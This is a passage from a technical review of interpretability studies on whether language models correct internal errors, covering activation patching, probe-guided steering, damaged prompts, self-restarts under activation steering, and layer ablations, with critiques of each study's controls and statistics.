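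The success rates of individual patches are more informative. In Llama they ranged from 18.2 percent at the weakest layer to 32.7 percent at the best, so an average patch did two to four times as well as the direct prompt. In one analysis, Mehrafarin and colleagues used the same relative position and layer for every problem, so the result can't be explained by searching for a lucky patch on each one. When the model had room for a long output, patching at the best such location in the first quarter of the chain recovered 80 percent of the problems, close to the accuracy of chain of thought.

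The inserted state seems mostly to start the model on a worked solution rather than deliver a finished one. After a successful patch, the model usually wrote out its working, even though the prompt had told it not to. Outputs with full written reasoning were right 62.5 percent of the time, while those that gave only a final answer were right 10.8 percent of the time, barely more than with the direct prompt. Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked best, although little of the arithmetic has been done by then, and patches from verbs worked better than patches from numbers. The repair then takes place over many newly generated tokens, not just in the layers above the patch.

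The paper's claim is that the solution is present even when the chain of thought fails. For problems where Llama's original chain was wrong, the median share of successful patches was 8.1 percent. Some of these successes may simply be second attempts, since a model that usually solves such problems when it writes out its working will sometimes get a failed one right if it starts again differently. Comparing patching with an equal number of fresh chains sampled without a patch could separate the two explanations.

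Mehrafarin and colleagues controlled for the effect of disturbance alone. On 100 problems in Llama, they took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced each inserted state with a partly or wholly random vector of equal length.

| Cosine similarity to the original state | Patches that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 0 (random direction) | 20.7% |

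The researchers conclude that roughly a fifth of the effect comes from disturbance and the rest from what the state contains. The decline suggests that the content matters, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because the researchers left out all the patches that had failed. That is the only reason the original states score 100 percent. Some decline was also inevitable, since any change can undo a lucky success.

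Mehrafarin and colleagues do not report how often random vectors succeed across all patches. The original states succeed 18 to 33 percent of the time, depending on the layer, so if random vectors succeeded 20.7 percent of the time, the states' content would explain little of their success. The true random rate is probably lower, because easy problems have more successful patches and therefore make up more of the selected set. The paper also does not report how many problems random vectors could recover if one success per problem were enough. If each attempt had a 20.7 percent chance, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time, so random vectors might also make most problems look recoverable.

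### States from a luckier run of the same prompt

A model that samples its words can answer the same prompt correctly one time and wrongly the next. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used this variation to compare repair with damage. On 27 of 61 prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave at least two correct and at least two hallucinated completions in 20 samples. For example, it continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with "Naypyidaw" and sometimes with "Yangon".

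Akarlar chose eight of these prompts and swapped states between a correct and a hallucinated run, one layer at a time, just after the first generated token, with 24 trials per layer in each direction. Inserting a state from the correct run fixed the hallucinated run in 16.0 percent of trials on average across the 28 layers, with a peak of 33.3 percent at layer 24. Inserting a state from the hallucinated run corrupted the correct run in 68.5 percent of trials on average, with a peak of 87.5 percent at layer 20. Akarlar interprets this to mean that models easily fall into hallucination and rarely get out of it.

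The best repair rate is the highest of 28 noisy measurements. Even if every layer had a true rate of 16 percent, there would be about a 55 percent chance that at least one reached 33.3 percent in 24 trials. The rates also varied between Akarlar's sweeps. At layer 20, three repair sweeps of the same condition gave 3, 5 and 7 successes out of 24, while one damage sweep gave 87.5 percent and another 58.3 percent. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory for this reason.

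The average repair rate, 16.0 percent, is the fairer figure, and it is only a little above the controls. Without any patch, a new sample was correct 10.4 percent of the time. Patching in a correct state from a different prompt fixed 12.5 percent of the hallucinated runs, as did patching in a state from another hallucinated run of the same prompt.

The rates of damage have no such controls. Judging them requires knowing how often an unpatched sample hallucinates. Akarlar reports only that 10.4 percent of samples are correct, which leaves up to 89.6 percent for hallucinations and unclear outputs. Hallucinated completions outnumbered correct ones on 18 of the 27 prompts. A patch that only made the model sample a new answer would therefore spoil many correct runs and repair few wrong ones, even if neither state were especially stable. Repair may be harder than damage, but this experiment can't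 separate that from the model's usual tendency to answer these prompts wrongly.

### States from another version of the model

Two versions of a model can represent the same information and still give different answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares two such versions, a base model and the same model after further training as an assistant (the post-trained model). Because the post-trained model develops from the base model, their internal states are similar enough to exchange directly. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved states between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, they first had to learn a translation between the two models' layers.

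Laubrock used two kinds of exchange between two versions of a model. The first, model stitching, joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, which shows at what depth the changed weights matter. The second runs both versions in full and replaces one version's states at chosen positions in one layer with the other's. This shows where in the prompt the states carry the difference between the versions.

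In one task, models judged whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Linear probes could read whether a statement was true with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in all six base models and their post-trained versions. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training repaired their answers. Stitching traced the repair to weights in the middle layers. From about halfway through the network, the states at the positions after the statement, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred the repair. In earlier layers, the states of the statement itself also contributed in the four models that Laubrock traced, strongly in one.

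In the other task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, post-training made the answers worse. Their sensitivity, d′, fell by 0.34 on average. d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the model's scores for the two kinds of text. It is 0 when the answers don't separate the two kinds and negative when they order them the wrong way round. In the two models with published checkpoints from each training stage, stitching located the change in the early layers. From mid-depth onward, however, the states that transferred the change were again those after the text.

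This second task shows why a patch can work somewhere other than where the problem started. The middle-layer states already contain the effects of the altered early weights, so exchanging those states transfers the change too. A researcher who exchanged states only in the middle layers might mistakenly conclude that the change arises there.

The two tasks also show that the receiving layers do not filter out bad states, since exchanged states improved results in one task and worsened them in the other. Whether a post-trained model is a good donor can depend on the kind of text. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to a model's training data, the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts, but on chat messages they began to rank the two kinds of text in the wrong order.

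### Steering towards a probe's answer

The repairs so far all copy a state that a model produced. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, instead used a probe to choose the direction in which to change a state. Each of their prompts assigns tasks to entities, as in "nurse: sweep" and "pilot: paint", then adds a block of distracting text and asks for one entity's task. The pairs are new on every trial, so the model can't answer from memory.

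When a model named the wrong task, a linear probe could sometimes still read the right one from the model's state. Across the 14 models with enough failures to measure, the probe was right on about 32 percent of those failures, compared with 12.5 percent for picking one of the eight tasks in the prompt at random. The probe's output also depended partly on which entity the question was about. When Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list unchanged and asked about each entity in turn, the probe identified that entity's task about 50 percent of the time on average, with a range of 11 to 98 percent between models. The probe was still wrong on most of the failures, which limits any repair that depends on it.

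For the repair, they used six pairs per prompt and eight models. During the test they compared the probe's answer with the model's, and if the two differed, they changed the state at the last position of the prompt:

new state = h + 0.5 × |h| × d

Here h is the original state and |h| is its length. The vector d has length 1 and points from the average state for the task the model output towards the average state for the task the probe predicted. If the model outputs "paint" and the probe predicts "sweep", the state moves towards "sweep" by half its length. If they agree, the state stays the same. Training the probe requires correct answers, but running the test does not.

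Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average (95 percent interval 6.6 to 28.0). Two were already close to perfect and gained about one point each. The six weaker models gained 22.0 points on average, and Pythia-1.4B gained 43.0. These are net gains over all test trials, measured without searching for a working patch trial by trial, so they are much better evidence than a rate that counts a trial as repaired if any patch works.

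The repair also made some correct answers wrong. Depending on the model, 64 to 97 percent of the originally correct answers stayed correct. The losses occur when the model is right and the probe is wrong, because the intervention then pushes the output away from the right answer. If the intervention always worked, the model would always give the probe's answer. The gain therefore depends on how much more accurate the probe is than the model, and on how strongly the chosen layer influences the output.

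Ravulapalli and colleagues separated these two factors by steering towards the true answer instead of the probe's. This repaired between 18 percent of failures, in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 100 percent, depending on the model. Even a perfect probe could therefore have achieved little at that layer in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Every correct answer was kept because the intervention does nothing when the model is already right. Adding a random vector of the same size repaired 2 to 18 percent of failures, so the direction matters in most models.

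The results depended on choosing a suitable layer. In a second implementation that intervened at a fixed site, the probe's direction repaired 24.5 to 59.3 percent of failures in four Pythia models, while random directions repaired 7.3 to 13.6 percent. In four small models from other families, the probe's direction repaired at most 18.9 percent, and steering towards the true answer repaired only 13.0 to 37.8 percent.

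In a study of clinical triage, one of the methods tested fixed 17 of 85 misses but broke 25 of 47 correct detections, which reduced the model's total detections from 47 to 39 of these 132 cases. Reporting only the 20 percent repair rate on misses would hide this loss. The method did no better than a random perturbation.

The tasks may explain part of the difference. Detection has only two possible answers, so any disturbance strong enough to flip a missed case can count as a repair. In the entity task, a disturbance has to produce one particular word out of six. With only two possible answers, it is therefore especially important to test random directions as a control and to count how many correct answers become wrong.

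### What a successful repair says about the cause

Ravulapalli and colleagues also edited the last layer by adding the direction that separates the right word from the wrong one in the output matrix. This repaired 99 to 100 percent of failures, the highest rate in the study. They used it only to confirm that their code worked, because such an edit raises the right word's score whatever caused the error. Nobody suspects the last layer of causing the failures, so a high repair rate at a layer doesn't show that the fault arose there. This also holds for earlier layers, where a sufficiently informative state can make up for a fault that arose elsewhere. Rates that are high at every layer are even weaker evidence of where the fault lies.

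A successful repair shows that the later layers can produce the right answer from the inserted state. But the same layers produced a wrong answer from the original state, so the experiment gives no evidence that they correct errors unaided. If they did, they should resist an inserted wrong state more than an inserted right one. Of the experiments here, only Akarlar's swaps tested this directly. The output followed inserted wrong states far more often than right ones, but the experiment lacked the baseline needed to tell how much of that the inserted states caused.

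## Recovery from damaged prompts and from steering

Typos or missing words in a prompt leave the model's components intact. If the model still answers correctly, there are two possible explanations. The damage may push the internal state off course until later layers correct it. Or the intact part of the prompt may contain enough information to keep the state on course throughout, which is redundancy in the prompt.

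### Number sequences and questions with missing parts

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained two small transformers without MLPs, one with 4 layers and one with 10, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences were undamaged, but dropout removed random parts of the models' states during training. They then replaced 10 to 90 percent of the numbers in new sequences of 40 to 140 numbers with zeros or other wrong values. When zeros replaced 10 percent of the numbers, the 10-layer model still predicted the next number correctly in 94.9 percent of cases. Its accuracy fell to 67.0 percent at 30 percent damage and 22.6 percent at 50 percent.

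They also tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension. They deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", shuffled letters inside words, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least.

To find out where the damage matters, Garg and Beck ran the damaged prompt and copied in states from the clean run at one layer, at either the damaged or the undamaged positions. They recorded how much the right answer's logit changed per position, ignoring the sign. After the first layer of the 10-layer model, patching a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. Three or four layers later, patching the undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all of the effect came from patching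 the last position. The pretrained models showed a similar shift, at a depth that varied with the task.

Garg and Beck describe this as two phases of restoration, but much of the pattern follows from how a transformer works. After one layer, the undamaged positions have had only one chance to receive information from the damaged ones, so their states are still close to those of the clean run and patching them changes little. After the last layer, the output depends only on the last position, so patching any other position has no effect. In the layers between, attention has to carry the influence of the damage from the damaged positions to the last one. The same shift would appear in a run that never recovers. Ignoring the sign also means that a patch that lowers the right answer's logit counts as much as one that raises it.

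### Whether the state leaves and returns

Garg and Beck provide better evidence by measuring, at each layer, the cosine similarity between the damaged and clean runs' states at the last position. If later layers correct the state, this similarity should fall and then rise again. In the 10-layer model, it stayed at about 0.95 at every layer when the model answered correctly, and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it answered incorrectly. On average, the state in successful runs stayed close to the clean one, which supports redundancy rather than later correction.

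This evidence has limits. The last position contains the same token in both runs, a comma, so the two states start out identical and the curve shows only how much of the damage reaches that position. The gap at the last layer is partly true by definition, because a final state that produces a different answer must differ from the clean one. A similarity of 0.95 can still include some disturbance, since two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by about a third of their length. The average could also hide a few runs in which the state did move away from the clean one and then return.

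The curves for the pretrained models are less clear, and Garg and Beck sampled only every fifth layer and the last one. In reading comprehension with deleted or replaced words, failing runs drifted away from the clean state in the late layers. On multiple-choice questions, failing and successful runs often both stayed close to the clean state. Garg and Beck do not describe runs leaving the clean state and then returning to it in either task.

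### What the damage left intact

The number sequences are highly redundant. In a sequence with a constant step, the answer is the last number plus the step. Garg and Beck never damaged the last number, and any two intact neighbours give the step. If 30 percent of a 40-number sequence is damaged, about 19 of its 39 neighbouring pairs remain intact on average, and at 50 percent about 9 do. The sequence therefore almost always contains enough information to find the answer, even at the damage level where the model was right only 22.6 percent of the time.

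Further training confirms that the model had left information unused. After Garg and Beck fine-tuned the 10-layer model on sequences with half the numbers set to zero, its accuracy fell to 50 percent at 90 percent damage, rather than at 40 percent damage as it had originally. Its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed (99.7 versus 99.9 percent).

In the multiple-choice tasks, only the question was damaged, not the answer choices. One question asks which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands together. With half of it deleted, the words "hands", "rubbing" and "skin" remain, followed by the choices "dry palms", "wet palms" and palms covered with oil or lotion. The choices alone can help a model find the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the choices without the question, on three datasets. In 11 of 12 cases,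 the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) cautions that a model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. Comparing accuracy at moderate damage with accuracy when the whole question is gone could show how much the surviving words contribute. Garg and Beck ran a condition with 100 percent damage but did not use it as a baseline for this comparison.

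Garg and Beck say they protected the answer in the reading comprehension passages, but in one of their printed examples the replacement procedure turned the answer "84%" into "and%". The model can't copy an answer that is no longer there, so some failures may be due to the missing answer rather than an inability to recover. Garg and Beck also acknowledge that pretrained models may succeed by remembering the fact from training rather than by using the prompt.

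### What the head ablations leave open

Garg and Beck also tested whether recovery depends on particular attention heads in the 10-layer model. They made 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer at a time attend equally to all earlier positions. The table gives percent accuracy on sequences damaged with zeros, averaged over the ten choices of layer.

| Numbers damaged | No ablation | 4 heads | 6 heads | 8 heads |
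|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| 30% | 67.0 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

They conclude that recovery relies on what has accumulated in the residual stream rather than on any single group of heads. But only attention can move information from the numbers to the last position, so some heads must be moving it. The other nine layers may do the same job as the ablated one, or compensate for its loss as GPT-2 Small's backup heads do. Averaging over layers can also hide an important one. If ablating one layer cut accuracy from 67 to 47 percent and ablating any of the other nine had no effect, the average would be 65.0 percent, the same as the figure for 8 heads at 30 percent damage. Results for each layer, and ablations of several layers at once, would help settle this.

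### Predicting failure and testing for linearity

In the pretrained models, a linear probe on the first layer's output at the last position predicted which damaged prompts would fail, with a mean AUC of 0.78. The AUC is the probability that the probe assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 0.5. The 10 percent of prompts that the probe rated riskiest included between 16 and 33 percent of all failures. Flagging these prompts could help a system decide when to ask the user for a cleaner one.

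The prediction is weaker evidence about how recovery works. Garg and Beck pooled light and heavy damage, so a probe could beat chance just by estimating how badly a prompt was damaged. They also counted every wrong answer as a failure, which can include questions the model would get wrong even with an undamaged prompt. Early predictability fits with redundancy, since the outcome would then depend mainly on what the prompt still contains. But a probe could equally learn which kinds of damage later layers can correct.

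Another test asked whether the rest of the network responds to the damage in proportion to its size. Let h be the clean state at the last position, e the difference between the damaged and the clean state there, and g the right answer's logit as a function of this state. Garg and Beck added a fraction α of e to h and compared the real change in the logit with the change predicted from the slope ∇g at h:

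error(α) = | g(h + αe) − g(h) − α ∇g·e |

At α = 0.25 the prediction was close for all runs. At α = 1 the error was up to 8 times as large in failing runs as in successful ones. Garg and Beck infer that failing runs enter a region where the logit's response is more strongly curved.

A simpler explanation is that e is larger in failing runs. They reject this because the ratio of the errors grew from about 2 at α = 0.25 to about 4 at α = 1, and they argue that a difference in size would keep it constant. But the formula already subtracts the part proportional to α, and if the remaining error were proportional to α², the ratio would be constant for a difference in curvature too. A growing ratio requires higher-order terms, and with those terms a larger e can also make the ratio grow. For example, suppose the error is s² + s³ in every run, where s is α times the length of e. For runs with lengths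 2 and 1, the ratio grows from 4.8 at α = 0.25 to 6 at α = 1.

The test could not identify correction, because the later layers' response would be exactly proportional to the disturbance whether they always cancelled half of it or passed it on in full.

### Misspelled words

The last position starts out undamaged, so a return to the clean state is more likely to appear at the damaged word. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, shuffled letters inside long words ("relationship" became "relatinioshp", for example) and gave the scrambled words to Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. A scrambled word usually splits into several tokens. They compared the state at the last of these tokens with the intact word's state at the same layer.

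The two states were unrelated at the start, and their similarity rose with depth. It ended close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only at about 0.5 when all of them were. Hiding the surrounding words made little difference, so the models seem to rebuild the word mainly from its letters. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Part of the rise may come from features that late-layer states share regardless of the word. A comparison with an unrelated word in the same place would show whether this is so.

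This is a real movement towards the clean state, but models do the same with correctly spelled words. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) split familiar words into unusual pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Around layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, the state at the last piece matched the whole word in more than 80 percent of cases. With typos, it matched the correctly spelled word in about 40 percent. The early state at "ts" is incomplete rather than mistaken, and the model assembles words from pieces whether or not there is a typo.

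Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for neurons that respond specifically to typos. They selected the 0.5 percent of neurons whose activity rose most when the prompt contained a typo, and set their activity to zero. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on prompts with a typo fell from 86 to 73 percent, but accuracy on clean prompts fell even more, from 100 to 84 percent. Zeroing random neurons made little difference. The selected neurons matter for reading in general, so this result does not show that they correct typos.

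### A steered model that restarts its answer

Activation steering also leaves a model's components intact. It adds a vector to the residual stream to push the text towards a topic or style, and the vector usually has to be large, perhaps partly because neighbouring layers oppose each other's contributions. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models as they answered 38 everyday questions. They took the vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's states into many features, each with its own direction. They chose features unrelated to the question and added the vector at one layer for every generated token. For each feature, they set the strength so that another model scored first attempts at about 30 out of 100.

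In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began to explain probability in terms of standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4 percent of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 percent of all answers. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted at most 1.2 percent of their answers and improved fewer than 1 percent. None of the 7,892 answers produced without steering contained a restart. Steering with vectors made from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar rate of successful restarts in Llama-3.3-70B, 3.6 percent, so the effect does not depend on the autoencoder.

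The comparison between models is less certain. McKenzie and colleagues steered the largest model at 41 percent of its depth, a layer they chose because it gave clearer results, and the others at 48 to 62 percent. They also say they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training.

Instructing the large model to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised its rate of restarts to 31.7 percent and its rate of successful restarts to 14.8 percent. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made restarts more common, but no more likely to succeed.

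To look for an internal cause, McKenzie and colleagues compared answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered the rate of restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and of successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Zeroing random features that were active as often and as strongly lowered neither rate (7.9 and 4.2 percent). The reduction is therefore specific to the 26 features, but most restarts still happened without them.

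The 26 features aren't a simple detector of off-topic text, because some are more active when the text is on topic. On 20 new prompts, zeroing only the on-topic features reduced successful restarts about as much as zeroing only the rest of the 26. Zeroing all 26 lowered the rate of successful restarts on these prompts from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, a difference of about three answers out of 239.

### Restarts that the text itself prompts

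A model that restarts its answer could be detecting the disturbance in its internal state or reacting to its own off-topic text. To test which, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for steered runs on the same questions. About 95 percent of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

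A further test asked why the model can stay on topic after a restart while the steering continues. For 447 restarted answers, a judge scored relevance in three conditions:

| Text under steering | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| New answer from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| Original text after the restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage, which was as long as the text after the restart, accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal response to the steering.

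Selection may also explain part of the difference. By definition, the restart improved the answer in each of these episodes, so the last row contains only successes, whereas the other two rows include whatever the model produced. A fairer comparison would cut each answer just after the words that mark the restart and have the steered model write several new continuations from there.

### Correction across tokens and across layers

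Each generated token has its own forward pass, which takes the text written so far as input. When the steered model writes its first sentence about body positions, the later layers in those passes have failed to cancel the vector's effect. The model restarts its answer many tokens later, when the off-topic text is already part of the input. This is much like recovering from a damaged prompt, because the original question is still in the input and shows the intended topic. The model can return to that topic without any layer restoring the state that the vector changed, and some of the vector's influence remains. In the probability example, the corrected answer included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law from optics.

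Experiments within a single forward pass give mixed results. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases tested in a Qwen and a Llama model, the subtraction removed the vector's effect on the task when done early enough, but not from about layers 18 to 25 onwards. The layers in between had not cancelled the vector themselves, or there would have been no effect left to remove.

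Later layers can also respond to a steering vector without undoing it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studies whether models can report that they are being steered. The signal for such a report fell at the layer where the vector was added, then recovered over the next six layers and rose above its unsteered level.

*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) comes closest to showing a state that moves away from its normal value and returns within one pass. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over many steps, and uses probes to read the model's internal estimate of how far along the process is. Pushing the state at layer 6 towards a different time moved this reading away from its normal value, but it had almost returned by the final layers, except when the push was towards an extreme value. Redundancy could also explain this return, because later layers could work out the time again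 from the number of tokens still masked in the input, without detecting an error. The probes also read only one property of the state, so they may have missed other changes that remained after the push.

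## Testing whether a layer corrects errors or matters to everything

Suppose a researcher collects 100 questions on which a model favours the wrong answer halfway through its layers but still outputs the right one. The researcher then weakens the last few layers, and the model now gets 29 of them wrong. This could happen because those layers corrected errors, or because they matter to every answer the model gives. To tell these apart, the researcher needs to know how often the same weakening causes wrong answers on questions where the model already favoured the right answer halfway through, and how often weakening other layers by the same amount causes wrong answers on the original 100.

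### How much ordinary predictions depend on one layer

Generic layer importance is how much altering a layer harms the model, whether or not there is an error to correct. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured it on a million tokens of ordinary text in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted one layer at a time and, in a separate test, swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. Some of the changed predictions may have been improvements, because they were compared with the intact model's predictions rather than the correct tokens.

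That range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it made the models spread their probability over very many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in Pythia, while GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping them did less harm than deleting them. Belrose and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that deleting any layer except the first barely raised the model's average prediction error.

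A correction test has to show an effect larger than these baseline figures. If deleting a late layer changes 15 percent of all predictions, then finding that it makes 15 percent of the corrected ones wrong again is no evidence that the layer corrects errors. Deleting the first layer makes nearly every answer wrong, so that layer would pass almost any test that only counts how many answers become wrong.

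Lad and colleagues also propose that the last layers remove leftover features that add noise to the prediction. They base this on finding more neurons that lower token probabilities than neurons that raise them in those layers. Removing such features resembles error correction, but they observed this pattern on ordinary text, without selecting cases where the model had been wrong at an intermediate layer.

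### Late layers that matter without responding to each other

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time and measured how far the output probabilities moved. They also measured how much each later layer changed what it added:

relative change in layer l = |cₗ − c′ₗ| / |cₗ|

Here cₗ is the layer's contribution in the intact run, and c′ₗ is its contribution when an earlier layer is missing. They took the largest value over all the tokens of ten maths problems, because some layers may matter only rarely.

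In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less but affected the output probabilities about as much. When Csordás and colleagues skipped second-half layers only at earlier tokens, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed. They conclude that these layers refine the prediction for the current token, mostly independently of each other.

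Layers like these would look like correctors in a scaling test, because the output needs what they add. But they barely adjust to one another, which is closer to outvoting an error than to actively responding to it. This result covers only disturbances that begin in the second half. Later layers change a lot after damage to the first half, but the measure has no sign, so a layer that cancels the damage and one that spreads it can get the same value. The pattern also varies between models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to work independently of each other, and the model starts to combine information across tokens only around layer 40.

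Csordás and colleagues also compared the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the stream it is added to. In much of the first half of the network, contributions pointed against the stream, which suggests that they were erasing part of it. In the second half, they pointed along it, whereas we would expect them to point against it if late layers worked mainly by cancelling earlier errors. But as with the cosines between neighbouring layers, comparing whole vectors can miss a change in one margin.

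Problems with higher-level maths or more reasoning steps did not depend more on the later layers either. This is only weak evidence against error correction, because the score measures only effects on later tokens and would miss a correction made at the answer itself.

### Why patching a late state restores the answer

Many patching experiments copy the full state at the answer position from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not. In the late layers, this is almost guaranteed to restore the right answer. The model computes its output from the last position's final state alone, so copying that state after the last layer reproduces the correct run's output exactly. A state copied a few layers earlier already makes up most of the sum that forms the final state.

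In an invented example, a 32-layer model ends with a margin of +2 in the right run and −2 in the wrong run. After layer 28 the margins are +1.5 and −1.5, so the last four layers add +0.5 in the right run and −0.5 in the wrong one. If we copy the right run's state into the wrong run after layer 28, the last four layers will probably add between −0.5 and +0.5, so the output margin will be between +1 and +2. The patch therefore recovers 75 to 100 percent of the gap between the two runs, whether or not any layer corrects errors.

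*Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) reports a rise of this kind. The experiment replaced the state at the last prompt token with one from another wording of the same question or, as a control, from a different question of the same type. The gap in recovery between the two was 0.02 at 40 to 50 percent of the depth and 0.80 in the last quarter. The paper cites this as a reason to study knowledge in the last quarter of the layers. But a late state carries the answer to the question it came from, so a state from a different question brings in a different answer, and the gap should widen with depth in any model that answers correctly.

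An early-layer control does not show whether a later layer corrects errors or matters to everything. In *Represented but Ignored*, a 2026 study of models that process speech, patching the answer position at layer 1 had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that swapping states does not produce the main result by itself. But at layer 1, attention has had little chance to bring information to the answer position, so there is little to swap. Patching in a state from an unrelated input, at a depth similar to that of the main experiment, would be a more informative control.

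In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), controlling for contamination from the source run barely changed the effect of patching at layers 39 and 48, but reduced it from 0.367 to 0.288 at layer 57. The paper notes that layer 57 is where one would expect a patch to copy the source's content wholesale.

### When recovery is the same at every layer

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, appended a right or a wrong one-token answer to each of 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. After a wrong answer, the logit lens at that token favoured the wrong answer over the right one, by about 11.5 to 1 at the most extreme layer in three of the models. Marín points out that the model may be rejecting the wrong answer or merely conforming to the token already in its input. A third run with an unrelated token in the same position could distinguish these explanations, but Marín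 has not yet done it.

To find the layers responsible, Marín copied states from the right run into the wrong run, one layer at a time. In LLaMA-2 13B, mean recovery was close to zero at every depth. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1.0 at every depth, including the first layer, and reached 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín excluded StableLM-2, arguing that a valid patch cannot restore the answer from the input to the first layer and that recovery cannot exceed 1. Marín's explanation is that the code took states from the wrong place in that model and inserted nearly finished ones at every layer.

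As described, though, the design should produce full recovery at every layer. The two prompts differ only in the appended token, and earlier positions cannot attend to it, so their states are identical in both runs. Copying the state at the appended token, even before the first layer, turns the wrong run into the right one. The near-zero result in LLaMA-2 13B therefore most needs explaining. Some sample answers in the paper are whole sentences, and early patches could fail with longer answers, but recovery should still approach 1 near the end. The value of 1.38 is odd in either case, although ratios with small denominators can produce it. The standard deviations are also close to 1 at most depths, so an average of zero could combine questions that recovered fully with others that moved the opposite way.

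A flat profile is therefore a reason to check the patch first. Copying a run's own state back into it should change nothing, and copying the answer position's state after the last layer should reproduce the source run's output exactly. Patching errors are easy to overlook. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes a model type whose layers return the running stream and their own output separately. A researcher who saves only the stream gets the state from one layer too early, which differs from the correct state by 31 percent of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90 percent at either end.

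A flat profile near zero can also come from redundancy. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) warns that patching a single layer may have no effect if many layers encode the same information, even when the model uses that information.

### A chosen band that was not special

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used the task that revealed the backup heads, which is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Early in training, Pythia-160M scores the repeated name, "John", above the correct one, "Mary", and is right on only 31.7 percent of the sentences. The researchers replaced the state at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 of 12 (numbered from 0) with the state from a sentence that had a third name in that position. The correct name's margin over the repeated name rose from −0.753 to +0.200.

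They then checked whether these layers were special, using a separately trained copy of the model and 300 sentences for each band of three layers.

| Layers patched | Change in margin | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | +0.447 | 0.378 to 0.520 |
| 3 to 5 (main analysis) | +0.388 | 0.322 to 0.458 |
| 6 to 8 | +0.443 | 0.395 to 0.496 |
| 9 to 11 | +0.133 | 0.113 to 0.153 |

Patching the band from the main analysis had no larger effect than patching either neighbouring band. If Dahiya and Blondin had reported only the +0.388 result, a reader might have concluded that the wrong preference arises in layers 3 to 5.

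The bands also overlap in their effects. The two sentences are identical before the second "John", so after the patch, every later layer at that position computes what it computed in the source run. Patching layers 0 to 2 therefore also changes the state there in layers 3 to 11. The bands differ in how many layers have already read the original state before the patch begins. Since patching from layer 6 works as well as patching from layer 0, while patching from layer 9 has much less effect, the damaging information probably leaves this position mostly in layers 7 to 9, after the band in the main analysis.

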